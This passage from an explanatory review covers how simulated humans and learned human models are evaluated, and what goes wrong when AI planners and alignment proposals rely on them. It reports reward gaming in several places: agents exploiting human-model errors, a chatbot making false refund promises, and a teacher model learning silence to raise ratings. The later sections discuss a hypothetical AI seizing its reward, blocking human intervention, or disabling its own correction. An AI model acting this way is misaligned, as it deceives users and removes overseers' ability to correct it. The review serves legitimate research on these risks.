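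These studies measure driving quality. The Waymo Open Sim Agents Challenge, a public competition run by the self-driving company Waymo, instead measures whether simulated traffic behaves like real traffic. According to *TerraZero* (2026), a model receives 1.1 seconds of a recorded scene and then controls up to 128 road users for the next eight seconds. It does this 32 times per scene. At ten steps per second, each free run has 80 steps.

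The score depends on how much probability the model's runs give to what really happened. For speed, the organisers estimate a distribution from the 32 runs and look up the probability of the real speed. *Artificial Intelligence for Modeling and Simulation of Mixed Automated and Human Traffic* (2026) lists the other features, which include acceleration, distance to other road users and distance to the edge of the road. The score uses nine features in all, and *Learning to Drive in New Cities Without Human Demonstrations* (2026) notes that collisions get extra weight. Because the score treats the features separately, it can miss unrealistic combinations, such as a normal speed in a place where people would slow down.

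In July 2026, *Controllable Sim Agents with Behavior Latents* reported a score of 0.7855 for the SMART-R1 model on the 2025 version of the challenge, where higher is better. The paper's own model, which lets users adjust the simulated drivers' behaviour, scored 0.7145. Most of the gap came from collisions and cars leaving the road, which the paper links to errors that build up over the eight seconds. Training for many of the leading models includes free runs.

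A high realism score doesn't guarantee that simulated drivers avoid collisions or finish their drives. *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data* (2026) compared a version of SMART trained on 52 days of human driving with self-play agents, which learned mainly by driving among copies of themselves. SMART scored highest on realism, at 0.755. The self-play agents scored 0.725 with some human data and 0.68 with none. Yet SMART collided more often than the self-play agents and completed fewer of its drives. People rarely collide, so frequent collisions are also unrealistic, but more natural speeds and distances can outweigh them in a combined score.

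### Simulated users of AI agents

Developers increasingly use simulated people to test AI agents that write software or create documents. Recordings of real users are of limited help because a new agent may act differently from the recorded one, and the user's recorded reply may then no longer make sense.

*SWE-WhatIf* (Kim, Wu and Kim, 2026) tested four main designs of simulated user on 89 real coding sessions. A language model rated each reply's similarity to the real user's reply from 0 to 100. Each simulator then wrote three replies in a row, so the later ones followed its own earlier replies, although the agent's turns still came from the recording. All four designs scored lower than they had on single replies, but their ranking stayed the same.

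| Simulator | One reply | Three replies in a row | Preference for the improved agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-WhatIf | 53.2 | 44.9 | 66.3% |
| SWE-Together | 51.3 | 40.4 | 55.6% |
| SWE-Interact | 35.0 | 31.4 | 50.6% |
| Goals only | 26.3 | 24.8 | 55.1% |

The last column comes from free runs with two new agents. The researchers told one agent to repeat the actions that the real user had objected to, and the other to avoid them. A realistic user should have an easier time with the second agent. The percentage is how often the second agent did better, based on how much of the work it finished and how many messages the simulated user had to send. Only the result for SWE-WhatIf was clearly better than chance.

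SWE-Together did almost as well as SWE-WhatIf on single replies, partly because its instructions contain the real user's later messages. But when the agent did something new, none of those messages fit. In 96% of its free runs, SWE-Together replied at least once by passively accepting the work or telling the agent to continue. The simulator given only a list of goals scored about half as high on single replies but distinguished the two agents about equally well.

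Free-run measures can be misleading too. In *On Evaluating User Simulators for Interactive Agents*, Zhou, Hsu and colleagues (2026) built ten faults into simulated users, such as pursuing the wrong goal or approving broken work, and checked whether existing evaluation methods gave the faulty versions lower scores. Three sets of measures from earlier studies detected five or six of the ten faults. The researchers' own new set detected all ten, but they designed it with these gaps in mind.

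One fault made simulated users leave before they had properly checked the agent's work. The standard simulated users talked longer than real people, so leaving early brought the average session length closer to the real one. Some of the statistics improved because these two errors partly cancelled out.

In another case, a real user wanted a YouTube channel about alternate history, while the simulated user chose internet mysteries and then asked for a matching name, logo and banner. This session got full marks on two of the earlier measures of keeping to the user's goal. Statistics over many sessions would not show the change of topic either, because both users asked for the same kinds of things in much the same way.

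Zhou and colleagues then compared six simulators on 351 real sessions, and none was best on every measure. The simulator whose ranking of AI agents was closest to real users' ranking came fourth at matching the overall statistics of users' behaviour. MIMESIS-9B tied for second on those statistics but was the worst at ranking agents.

### Simulated office days

The same problem appears in simulations of longer stretches of ordinary activity. Cheng, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Behavioral Fidelity of Long-Horizon Human Activity Simulations*, recorded a shared office for 43 hours and simulated the days of five people who worked there. In some versions of the simulation, a language model chose each activity based on a description of the person. Another version chose activities using statistics from the recordings, including how often one activity followed another and what the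 person usually did at that time of day.

The statistical version was much better at matching which activity came next. Its divergence from the real pattern was 0.107, compared with 0.31 to 0.36 for the versions that relied on the language model. It also got the total time spent on each activity almost exactly right. But its simulated workers changed activity about 65 times a day, when the real people did so about 27 times. The language-model versions were closer, with 12 to 16 changes. (The simulated days lasted eight hours and the real ones about seven, which explains only a small part of the excess.)

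The statistical version also made each person's days too similar to one another. The average divergence between two days of the same person was 0.097 for the real people, but only 0.018 in the simulation. The researchers tested it against the same recordings it had used, so a lack of relevant data can't explain the difference. Knowing how often a meeting follows computer work isn't enough to reproduce a particular day, when someone might skip all meetings because of a deadline.

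Averages over the whole office made every version look more accurate than it was for individuals. If one simulated person takes too many breaks and another too few, the office total can still be right.

### Which test suits which use?

A replay test is the right test for a program that predicts only the next action and is then given the person's real action. An example is a shop's program that loads the product page a customer will probably open next. Replay tests are also an easy way to rule out very poor simulators before anyone builds an environment for free runs.

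Forecasting total sales requires free runs. Predicting the effect of a change is harder, because a simulator can match today's totals and still respond too weakly or too strongly to the change. The best check is to compare the simulator's predicted effects with the results of past experiments it didn't train on, in both size and direction. Lu and colleagues think that language-model shoppers may already be good enough for finding usability problems, but not for replacing A/B tests, where small errors can change the conclusion.

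A simulated user for testing AI agents should rank known agents the way real users do, and should react differently when an agent improves. If it represents a particular person, developers should also check that it keeps that person's goals and requirements throughout the session. For simulated traffic, developers should look at collisions separately from the overall realism score, because a self-driving car's safety depends on rare events that have little effect on an average.

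## What goes wrong when an AI plans around a learned model of a person?

A planner uses a human model to choose its own actions. Suppose a shop's program can show a discount, show a comparison of products or do nothing while somebody looks for a kettle. It could plan like this:

1. Pick a possible first action, such as showing the comparison.
2. Use the human model to predict how the shopper would respond.
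3. Work out which page comes next, pick another action, and repeat until the session ends or reaches the horizon.
4. Add up the rewards along the way, such as the profit on each sale. The average over many such runs is the plan's predicted value.
5. Repeat all this for other plans, and carry out the first action of the plan with the highest predicted value.

Many planners replan after each of the person's actual responses, so a wrong prediction about the last step doesn't carry into the next plan. But each new plan still depends on predictions about everything that follows.

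With three possible actions per step, there are 59,049 sequences of ten actions, so checking every plan soon becomes impossible as plans get longer. Developers often use reinforcement learning instead. The program plays thousands of sessions with the human model, and training makes the actions that led to high rewards more likely. This method also searches for the behaviour with the highest predicted value, so it has the same weaknesses.

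### How errors in the model affect a plan's predicted value

The standard result on this is the simulation lemma, which goes back to Kearns and Singh (2002), in *Near-Optimal Reinforcement Learning in Polynomial Time*. It limits how far a plan's predicted value can be from its true value. Suppose that the planner knows exactly how the shop's pages work, and that each step earns a reward between 0 and 1, which depends on the page the shopper has reached. Suppose also that in every situation, the model's probabilities for the shopper's next action are within a total variation distance of ε of the true ones. For a task of T steps, the lemma says

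|predicted value − true value| ≤ ε × T(T − 1)/2

The possible error grows roughly with the square of the horizon T, for the same reason as in the T²ε bound for cloned models. A wrong prediction at the first step can affect T − 1 later rewards, one at the second step can affect T − 2, and so on, which adds up to T(T − 1)/2.

*An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma* (Lobel and Parr, 2024) shows that this formula overestimates the error in long tasks because it counts some mispredicted probability more than once. The paper instead tracks how much the predicted and real situations overlap. Each step preserves at least a fraction 1 − ε of the remaining overlap, so the overlap after t steps is at least (1 − ε)ᵗ. The error in the total reward is then at most T − (1 − (1 − ε)ᵀ)/ε. The table compares the two limits for ε = 0.01.

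| Steps (T) | Original limit | Lobel and Parr's limit | Largest possible error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.45 | 0.44 | 10 |
| 100 | 49.5 | 36.6 | 100 |
| 200 | 199 | 113 | 200 |
| 500 | 1,248 | 401 | 500 |

No general limit can be lower than Lobel and Parr's, because some tasks reach it exactly. Suppose the shop earns one point for every step at which the shopper is still there. The model predicts that nobody ever leaves, but 1% of the remaining shoppers actually leave after each step. Over 100 steps, the predicted value is 100 and the true value is 63.4. *Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning* (2026) concludes that any improvement has to come from training the simulator differently rather than from a better proof.

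If only the final outcome matters, and its value is at most 1, the error grows more slowly. *Predict the Reward, Not the World* (2026) proves that imperfect simulation then adds at most εT to the error, and never more than 1. For a ten-step session with ε = 0.01, the added error is at most 0.1.

Lobel and Parr also give a limit on how much a planner can lose by trusting its predictions. If every plan's predicted value is within 0.1 of its true value, the planner may overrate the plan it chooses by 0.1 and underrate the best plan by 0.1, so the chosen plan is at most 0.2 worse than the best one.

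In the lemma, ε has to cover every situation that any plan could lead to, but a replay test doesn't cover all of them. *Reward-Free Curricula for Training Robust World Models* (2023) proves a less demanding version, which averages the model's error over the situations that the plan visits when it runs inside the model. A replay test doesn't measure that average either.

### New behaviour from the planner puts people in new situations

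Even if the model has predicted every action correctly so far, a planner can cause distribution shift by doing something that nobody did in the recordings. If the shop has never offered a discount to people who were comparing kettles, the recordings don't show how they would respond. Some might buy at once, and others might keep browsing in the hope of a bigger one.

*A Survey on Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2022) presents a version of the simulation lemma, which limits how far a plan's predicted value can be from its real value. One term in the limit depends on the model's error on the recorded data, and another on how much the new plan differs from the behaviour that produced the data. More recordings of the old behaviour can shrink the first term but not the second.

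People may also behave differently because their partner is a machine. *CoGrid & the Multi-User Gymnasium* (2026) reports that, in studies of the cooking game Overcooked, pairs of people improved gradually as they worked out a shared strategy. People with an AI partner tended to deliver the finished dishes and leave the AI to put onions in the pot. Training data from pairs of people would not include this division of labour.

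### The best-looking plan is usually overrated

A planner that chooses the plan with the highest predicted value also tends to choose one whose value the model overestimates, even if the model's errors are zero on average. Suppose 100 plans are equally good, and the errors in their predicted values are independent and normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1. The planner picks the plan with the largest overestimate, which is about 2.5 on average. With 10 plans the average is about 1.5, and with 10,000 it is about 3.9. Searching more plans therefore makes the prediction for the chosen plan less accurate, even though the model hasn't changed.

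Real plans differ in quality, so the search also finds some that are truly better. Suppose the true values of the 100 plans are also normally distributed, with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The table shows the average results as the model gets worse.

| Standard deviation of the errors | Predicted value of the chosen plan | True value of the chosen plan |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.51 | 2.51 |
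| 1 | 3.55 | 1.77 |
| 3 | 7.93 | 0.79 |

Even when the model's errors are three times as large as the real differences between plans, the planner does better than choosing at random, which would give a true value of 0. But the predicted value rises as the model gets worse, so someone who compared these three planners by predicted value would pick the one with the worst model.

Similar plans have similar errors, so a planner overrates its top choice less when it chooses from 100 variations on one idea than when it chooses from 100 unrelated plans. But errors are likely to be largest for unusual plans, because the model has little relevant data. Suppose that out of 100 equally good plans, 90 are familiar, with errors that have a standard deviation of 0.5, and 10 are unusual, with a standard deviation of 3. One of the ten unusual plans will look best about 98% of the time. A planner that chooses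 the plan that looks best therefore tends to end up in situations where its model of the person is least reliable.

Reinforcement learning has the same problem. *Optimal Behavior Prior* (Yang, Carroll and Dragan, 2022) points out that training an agent to do as well as possible with a fixed human model gives the agent an incentive to exploit the model's biases. During training, the agent can reach situations that never come up when two people play together, and a strategy that earns a high reward there may depend on the model responding in a way no person would.

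### Training a cooking partner with cloned players

*On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination* (Carroll, Shah and colleagues, 2019) reports the best-known test of whether planning with a learned human model helps. The test uses a simplified version of Overcooked with five kitchens. The players put three onions in a pot, wait 20 steps for the soup to cook, put it in a dish and deliver it for 20 points. At each step, a player can move in one of four directions, do nothing, or interact with whatever is in front of them.

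Carroll and colleagues recorded about 16 games between pairs of people in each kitchen. They split the games into two sets and used behaviour cloning to train a separate human model on each. The first model was the AI agent's partner during training. The second, called the "proxy", took the place of a new person in tests, so an agent couldn't score well just by exploiting chance errors in its training partner.

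They compared this agent with two kinds that learned without human data. One trained by self-play, with a copy of itself as its partner, and the other trained in a small population of agents. Both did very well with partners of their own kind but much worse with the proxy. The agent trained with the cloned model did better with the proxy than either of these, though not as well as an agent trained with the proxy itself.

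Self-play has produced very strong programs for competitive games, where an opponent's mistakes can only help a program that has prepared for perfect play. In a cooperative game, a partner's mistake hurts both players. In an example from Carroll and colleagues, the AI picks an option that would earn 8 points if its partner made the best response, but the partner chooses differently and they earn only 1.

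In the kitchens, self-play agents learned habits that worked only with a partner who shared them. In one kitchen they used only the top pot, and sometimes waited beside it for soup while the other player filled the bottom one. In a ring-shaped kitchen they usually stuck to one direction and kept bumping into the human player until that player gave way. The agent trained with the cloned model used both pots and changed direction more readily.

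Carroll and colleagues then recruited 60 people online, each of whom played all five kitchens with one of the three kinds of agent. The agent trained with the cloned model scored higher than the other two in three kitchens and about the same as the better of them in the remaining two. Its advantage across all five kitchens was statistically significant against both self-play (p = 0.01) and population training (p < 0.01).

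The advantage was smaller than in the tests with the proxy. Carroll and colleagues suggest that people learned how to work with the self-play agents during a game, which the proxy couldn't do. They also think training with the cloned model helped less in two of the kitchens because the model played much worse than people do there.

The result also depends on which games are counted. Carroll and colleagues left out of the main analysis about 40 games in which people mostly watched the AI or got in its way, perhaps to find out what would make it fail. With these games included, the advantage over self-play fell just short of significance (p = 0.06). Leaving them out makes sense for measuring cooperation between willing partners, but people who test an AI's limits also use it, and a model trained on games between cooperative pairs doesn't represent them.

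### A planner that got stuck

In a further experiment, Carroll and colleagues showed how badly planning around a slightly wrong model can go. In two of the kitchens, they replaced the trained agent with a search program that used the human model's predictions to look for a nearly optimal plan. To keep the search manageable, they made the human model always take its most probable action.

The program did well when it had the exact model that was controlling its partner. When it planned with the first cloned model but played with the proxy, the two players often got stuck in a loop for the rest of the game and earned little or nothing. Both models came from games in the same kitchen, so they probably differed less from each other than either did from a real person.

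Removing the randomness partly caused the loops. If both players always do the same thing in the same situation, they can repeat a failed attempt forever. Even before this change, the cloned models sometimes repeated an action that achieved nothing, such as walking into the other player. Carroll and colleagues therefore made a model take a random action after it had been stuck for three steps.

A trained agent could learn to exploit a rule like this by standing in the way and waiting, because the model will soon make a random move, whereas a person might wait too. Carroll and colleagues don't report that this happened, but they warn that cloning leaves a human model open to distribution shift that reinforcement learning "will exploit".

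### Good scores with clones, different scores with people

Later researchers often used these cloned players to test new agents, which only works if the clones resemble people closely enough. *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased* (Yu, Gao and colleagues, 2023) compared the clones' games with the original human games in three kitchens. For each game, the researchers measured the share of onions a player put in the pot and the share of soups that player delivered. People divided the work in many ways, but the clones reproduced only a narrow range of them. Yu and colleagues conclude that agents can't be fully compared by their scores with clones.

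They compared four ways of training an agent without human data. Three used artificial partners that all tried to earn as many points as possible. In the fourth, hidden-utility self-play, many of the partners also had other preferences, such as picking up tomatoes. The table shows the average points when 12 people played with each of the four agents in Counter Circuit, the hardest of the three kitchens.

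| Training method | With cloned players | With real people |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden-utility self-play | 107 | 157 |
| Maximum-entropy population | 110 | 136 |
| Fictitious co-play | 94 | 123 |
| Trajectory diversity | 57 | 109 |

The top two methods score almost the same when playing with clones, but with people the first is ahead by about 21 points, roughly one extra soup per game. Yu and colleagues slowed the agents down for the games with people, so the columns can be used to compare methods but not to compare people with clones. In an easier kitchen, hidden-utility self-play was 17 points ahead of fictitious co-play in one of the two roles with clones, but 3 points behind with people, probably because all the methods had reached the highest possible score there.

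The difference was even larger with a partner that none of the clones resembled. For a kitchen with both onions and tomatoes, Yu and colleagues wrote a simple program that always put tomatoes in the pot. The agent from hidden-utility self-play averaged 278 points with this partner. The other three averaged between 16 and 23 because they kept adding onions to the tomatoes, and mixed soups earned nothing. Some of the real players in this kitchen also preferred tomatoes, although onion soup earned points faster.

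*Evaluating the Robustness of Collaborative Agents* (Knott, Carroll and colleagues, 2021) tested for such failures more systematically. Each test puts an agent in an unusual situation where the sensible action is obvious. In one, the partner has stopped playing, so the agent should deliver the soup itself. In another, a dish the agent needs is already on the counter. None of the agents trained by reinforcement learning passed more than 65% of the tests. A hand-written program that plans its tasks passed 86% of the tests with unusual kitchen situations and 95% of those with awkward partners, but it did less well when it had to remember what the partner had done.

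These pass rates were often inconsistent with the average rewards the agents earned when playing with human models they hadn't trained with. For example, starting some training games from situations in recorded human games made the agents pass more tests, but their average reward stayed the same or fell. Training with a mixture of clones and hand-written partners raised the average reward without clearly improving the pass rate, most likely because the models used to measure reward were the same kind of mixture.

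Knott and colleagues first tried to measure robustness by having agents play with real people, but people differed so much that only a very large study would have given clear results. A small user study can show that an agent is better on average and still miss a rare failure that many users would eventually run into.

### Recent work on cooperation with people

Some recent papers still rely on clones for both training and testing. Hao, Nakisa and colleagues (*BCR-DRL*, 2024) trained agents in Overcooked with extra rewards for exploring unusual actions, and report about 20% more reward than earlier methods. The agents' partners were Carroll and colleagues' cloned players, and Hao, Nakisa and colleagues acknowledge that the method's performance depends on the accuracy of the human model. The 20% gain was therefore measured with those clones, and is little evidence of how the agents would perform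 with people.

In *Inner Speech as Behavior Guides*, Trivedi, Sharma and Parkes (2026) tried to make the clones more realistic. They argue that existing methods don't capture how varied human behaviour is or how much it depends on the past. Their human model periodically uses its recent history to generate a representation of a short description of what it is doing, which then guides its actions. It earned more points in Overcooked than other cloned models, but its partners were again models of people.

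Zhang, Liang and colleagues took another approach in the newest large test with people, *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination* (2026). They first trained several self-play agents in a wide range of computer-generated kitchens, then trained a new agent to cooperate with all of them, including earlier and less skilled versions. When 73 people played with this agent and five others in two kitchens, the new agent earned the most points on average, and people rated it as more adaptable and less frustrating than the others. It had never trained in either kitchen, while four of the other five had trained specifically for them.

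This supports an alternative explanation that Carroll and colleagues considered for their own results. Training with a cloned player might help partly because the clone acts more randomly than a self-play partner, which exposes the agent to more situations. They doubted that this was the whole explanation, but suggested that self-play might work much better if one agent had to learn many kitchens. According to Zhang and colleagues, a 2025 study found that it did, and that adding varied partners improved the results further.

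None of the six agents in the new study had trained with a clone of real players, so the study doesn't show that recordings of people are useless. The winning agent also learned something like a model of people, because in training it had to predict the next state of the game, which depends partly on what its partner does. It could predict real people's movements better than chance.

Clones weren't misleading in this case. Zhang and colleagues also tested the agents with cloned players, and the same agent came out on top.

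### When is an inaccurate human model better than none?

A planner without a human model still relies on some assumption about people. Self-play, for example, prepares an agent for a partner that acts like the agent. Carroll and colleagues found that this assumption predicted people's actions in the games with real players much less accurately than the cloned models did. Their study therefore compared a flawed model of people with a worse one, which helps explain why the flawed model was useful.

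Training with a cloned human model can also work less well than self-play. Yang and colleagues trained one human model for many kitchens, without the hand-designed description of the game that Carroll and colleagues had given their clones. Agents trained with this model did worse than self-play agents when paired with simulated people. They did better than self-play agents when Yang and colleagues started the cloning from a network that already played well, which then only had to learn from the limited human data how people differ from a skilled player.

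So whether a human model is worth using depends on how it compares with the alternative in the situations that the plan will create. The predicted score doesn't show this. In the example with 100 plans, one planner predicted 7.93 for a plan worth 0.79, while another predicted 2.51 for a plan worth exactly that. Most simulators in the shopping platform's A/B test were also far off about the size of the improvement. To find out what a plan is worth, developers have to try it with people, preferably people who played no part in choosing it.

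## What does this mean for alignment proposals that rely on imitating or modelling people?

Researchers in AI alignment try to make AI systems do what people want. Some proposals use a human model to keep a powerful AI close to human behaviour, to supervise it, or to work out what it should aim for. They all rely on the model in situations that no recording covers, where a good replay score guarantees little.

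### Keeping an AI close to an imitated person

A program that trains to earn rewards may find ways to earn them that nobody wanted. For example, a customer-service program that earns a reward for each satisfied customer may promise refunds that don't exist. A common safeguard is to subtract a penalty for behaving differently from a human model, so that training maximises

E[R] − β × D(π‖π₀)

Here R is the total reward on a path, π is the program's policy, π₀ is the human model, and D is the Kullback-Leibler divergence between their whole paths. The number β sets the size of the penalty. If the program chooses every step itself, as when it writes a reply word by word, the best policy is

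π(path) ∝ π₀(path) × exp(R(path)/β)

as *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) derives. If the human model gives a path a probability of zero, so does the program, however high the reward.

But a trained model rarely gives anything a probability of exactly zero. Suppose real employees never make the false promise, the human model makes it in 1% of replies, and the promise earns one unit more than any other reply. With β = 1, the program makes the promise in about 3% of replies. With β = 0.2 the share is 60%, and with β = 0.1 it is more than 99%.

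The 1% would barely show in a replay test, because it raises the log loss of a whole reply by only 0.01. A program that always makes the promise has a divergence of only 4.6 nats from the human model, but an infinite divergence from the employees. Training keeps the employees' divergence from the model small, and the penalty does the same for the program's divergence from the model, but the program's divergence from the employees can still be large.

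Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) argue in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* that this problem is especially serious in new situations, and that more data hardly helps. They consider an idealised imitator that starts with every computer program that might describe the person, gives shorter programs more weight, and updates the weights with Bayes' rule. For any program that fits the recordings of the person, there is another that behaves identically until some event that has never happened before, then does whatever earns the most reward. Both programs fit the recordings equally well, however many there are, because the event isn't in them.

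The second program has less weight only because it is longer. If its extra instructions take 20 bits, it has about a millionth of the first program's weight. A policy that chases reward after the event then diverges from the imitator by at most about 14 nats. Real instructions would probably be longer, but this bound doesn't depend on how long the policy keeps chasing reward. More recordings help only because they gradually leave fewer simple events that haven't happened yet. Cohen and colleagues prove that the complexity of the simplest event yet to happen grows more slowly than any computable function that increases without limit.

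The argument is worrying only if the behaviour that earns the most reward is harmful and the program is capable enough to find it. Cohen and colleagues have in mind a very capable program that takes control of its own reward and stops people from intervening.

Penalising the total variation distance instead would be worse, because the program would then provably raise the probability only of the actions that earn the most reward, even if the human model were perfect.

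### A teacher who says nothing

No computer can run the idealised imitator, so Cohen and colleagues tested part of the argument with Mixtral, an open language model. Their program played a teacher in a written conversation, and Mixtral played the student. A separate model rated how positive the student's replies sounded, and higher ratings earned the program more reward. Mixtral also served as the model of a human teacher. The program had a fixed limit of 10 or 20 nats of divergence from that model over the whole conversation, instead of a penalty.

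With 20 nats, the program learned to say nothing. With 10 nats, it did so less consistently. An empty reply from the student counted as neutral and earned half the maximum reward, and silent exchanges are so short that many fit into one conversation. The program used much of its 20-nat budget on the first few silences. After that, staying silent used almost none, because Mixtral predicted that a silent teacher would stay silent. The copycat problem works in a similar way.

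Another language model compared the conversations and chose Mixtral's own teacher over the 10-nat version 85% of the time and over the 20-nat version 89% of the time.

A program with a budget of 10 nats can always do something that the human model does in one conversation out of 22,026. Cohen and colleagues think that real teachers fall silent in this way even less often. If so, the program diverged from people by more than its budget. They didn't measure this, though, and Mixtral learned from general text rather than from recordings of teachers. Silence is also harmless. But the experiment does show that a program can switch a human model to a simple, unusual pattern while diverging little from it, which is an important step in the theoretical argument.

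It also shows why the budget should apply to the whole path. When the researchers lengthened the conversations without changing the total budget, the teacher was silent at least as often, even though the average divergence per word was lower.

### An imitator that asks for help

Cohen, Hutter and Nanda (2021), in *Fully General Online Imitation Learning*, designed an imitator that avoids acting on uncertain predictions. It keeps a set of plausible models of the person and gives each action the lowest probability that any of them gives it. These probabilities usually add up to less than 1, and the remainder is the probability that the imitator asks the person to choose.

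Suppose that under one plausible model, a travel agent recommends Italian restaurants 60% of the time and French ones 40%, and under another, the agent recommends each half the time. The imitator picks Italian 50% of the time and French 40%, and asks the agent the remaining 10% of the time.

In a simulated test, the imitator took over from an agent who recommended restaurants to three fussy clients. The clients would quit if the recommendations clearly stopped matching their tastes. Of 32,768 time steps, about 12,300 required a recommendation. Over 20 runs, the imitator requested help about 487 times per run on average, and no client quit.

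The guarantees rest on two assumptions. The person's true policy must be among the candidates, and the threshold for counting a model as plausible must be low enough. With high probability, the true policy then always stays in the plausible set, which has several consequences:

- The imitator never chooses an action that the person would never take.
- It asks for help less and less often. (The expected sum of the cubes of its probabilities of asking is finite, even over an unlimited time.)
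- The limit on the divergence between its whole paths and the person's grows roughly as T^(2/3), so a task eight times as long raises the limit only about fourfold.

The design also limits how likely rare disasters can become. The imitator takes any given action itself with a probability no higher than the person's, and otherwise asks the person. If the probability of asking never exceeds θ, each action is at most 1 + θ times as likely as when the person acts alone. With θ = 4%, any outcome of a 100-step task is at most 51 times as likely, so a disaster with a one-in-a-billion chance when the person acts alone would have less than a one-in-19-million chance with the imitator.

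Cohen and colleagues prove a more general theorem that doesn't assume a limit on θ, but its bound is very loose. With two possible actions, a threshold of 0.01 and an initial weight of 10% on the true policy, the theorem gives no guarantee for even a single step unless the person would cause the disaster less than once in 10³⁴⁵ attempts.

In the 2024 paper, Cohen and colleagues recommend penalising divergence from this kind of imitator. The imitator's probability for each action is never higher than the person's, so a program diverges at least as much from the imitator as from the person. Any program within 10 nats of the imitator is therefore also within 10 nats of the person, which an ordinary human model can't guarantee.

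This approach has several drawbacks. Someone has to be available to answer questions, staying close to human behaviour may prevent the program from using abilities that people lack, and nobody knows an efficient way to compute a good approximation. The biggest problem is probably the assumption that the true policy is among the candidates, which Cohen, Hutter and Nanda accept is often unrealistic. If every plausible model is wrong in the same way, they may all predict an action the person would never take, and the program won't consult the person before taking it.

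### Building an overseer from many imitated people

A person can't easily check the work of an AI that is much more capable than they are. In *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts*, Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei (2018) propose iterated amplification, which trains an AI on hard tasks by combining solutions to easier ones. In the imitation version, a person answers a hard question by splitting it into parts and giving each part to a copy of an AI assistant. A new, faster assistant then learns to imitate the whole team, and the person uses copies of it to answer even harder questions.

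Errors can build up at each round. Suppose the team combines ten calls to the assistant in every answer, one bad call spoils the answer, and errors are independent. If the assistant fails 1% of the time, the team fails 9.6% of the time, and a new assistant that perfectly imitates the team also fails 9.6% of the time. After another round, the assistant fails 63% of the time.

In 2016, Paul Christiano suggested a remedy for this problem, which he called reliability amplification. Three copies of the assistant, instead of one, discuss each question, propose answers and vote on them. If two good copies can always recognise each other's answers as good, the vote goes wrong only when at least two of the three copies fail. The table shows the assistant's failure rate with and without voting on every call.

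| Rounds | No voting, starting at 1% | Voting, starting at 1% | Voting, starting at 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 1% | 5% |
| 1 | 9.6% | 0.3% | 7% |
| 2 | 63% | 0.03% | 13% |
| 3 | 99.996% | 0.0002% | 39% |

With these numbers, voting makes the assistant more reliable in every round if its initial failure rate is below about 3.5%, and less reliable if it is above that.

Christiano didn't assume that voting would work this well. If 99 answers are good and one is bad, and the copies with good answers can't tell which one is bad, the failure rate stays at 1%. A task with many steps is harder still, because the copies may have different plans, and choosing one copy's first action may commit them all to a plan that only that copy understands. A bad copy that is much more capable than the others could also persuade them. Christiano wrote that if reliability amplification doesn't work well,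 cascading failures could be fatal to attempts to build a powerful, trustworthy system from weak parts.

The table also assumes that the copies fail independently, which is doubtful for copies of the same model. If every copy gets the same 1% of questions wrong, voting can't correct those errors. Similarly, a chess model trained on many players still falls for a trap that most of them miss. But when errors cluster on certain questions, they also spoil fewer answers, so the original problem is smaller.

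### Yudkowsky's objection and Christiano's answers

In 2018, Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, objected more broadly that training gives only an approximate copy of a person. An exact copy of a trustworthy person would be as trustworthy as the person, but the safety of an approximate copy depends on what kind of errors it makes. A copy that was slightly less intelligent and otherwise identical might be fine, but one that merely seemed human to a judge could have any flaw that the judge couldn't detect.

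Yudkowsky expects trained models to respond strangely to some inputs that look ordinary. A large system that searches hard for good answers will produce many unusual inputs, so it may run into these flaws much more often than tests on typical questions suggest. Even if every part behaves well, the whole system may not, because no part needs to understand what the whole is doing.

Yudkowsky was also concerned that the AI doing the imitating might introduce errors on purpose. Suppose a system of imitated people exchanges a quadrillion messages, and changing a billion of them is enough to corrupt the result. An untrustworthy imitator would then need to shift only a millionth of its probability to harmful messages. He estimated that reaching odds of 1,000 to 1 against such an imitator would take about seven million samples of real human behaviour, each representing a day's work, so no ordinary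 replay test would come close to detecting it.

Christiano agreed that perfect imitation is implausible but said the approach doesn't rely on it, since the imitators can make plenty of mistakes as long as none of them is working towards something harmful. He guessed that a cleverer method would need only a small, fixed number of samples for each bad imitator, but he didn't present such a method.

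Christiano's answer on unusual inputs resembles DAgger. As the system produces new kinds of questions, developers keep training the assistant on them, which limits the total number of errors, according to results from online learning. Christiano accepted that this isn't enough when a single error is irreversible, for example if the system disables the process that would correct it. For such cases, he wants the amplified system to search repeatedly for inputs that would make the new assistant behave badly. This search can fail fairly often and still be useful, because it can run many times. But Christiano said the approach is doomed if no method can find the dangerous inputs.

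He thought there was a more than one-in-three chance that alignment methods will keep working as AI systems grow, without a lot of extra work each time. He understood Yudkowsky to put the chance that they won't at more than 90%. Both figures were personal judgements.

According to *Prize for probable problems*, Christiano also paid Wei Dai $5,000 for objections about how hard it is to teach an AI, in small pieces, to accept correction. He paid another $3,000 to a commenter who argued that it is harder than it seems to reduce the number of inputs that make such a system fail.

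In *A positive case for how we might succeed at prosaic AI alignment*, evhub (2021) suggested training an AI whose only goal is to choose the action that a person with many such AIs as helpers would choose. Yudkowsky replied that faithful copies of people would arrive years too late, and that imperfect ones would become deadly when they did large amounts of work. evhub agreed that it isn't safe to amplify a model just because it behaves like a trusted person, since it may have different goals that happen to produce similar behaviour. The proposal therefore needs a way to check the model's goals other than comparing its actions with a person's.

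### Inferring what people want from what they do

An AI can try to work out people's goals and pursue those instead of copying people. This approach, called inverse reinforcement learning, needs a model of how a person with given goals would act. It picks the goals that make the recorded actions most probable under that model. If the model is wrong, the AI may mistake a person's errors for preferences.

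For example, suppose a person can walk to a small reward nearby or a larger one further away, and is too short-sighted to notice the larger one. An AI using the Boltzmann model, which assumes that people rarely make mistakes that lose them a lot of reward, would infer that the person values the nearby reward almost as much as the larger one. *Human irrationality* (2021) tested several kinds of simulated irrationality and found that always using the Boltzmann model harmed the AI's inferences far more than the irrationality did when the AI modelled it correctly.

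In *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) examine how accurate a human model must be to infer a person's goals. They prove that when actions are continuous, a model can be as close as we like to the person's true behaviour in every situation and still, in the worst case, lead to nearly the largest possible error in the inferred goals.

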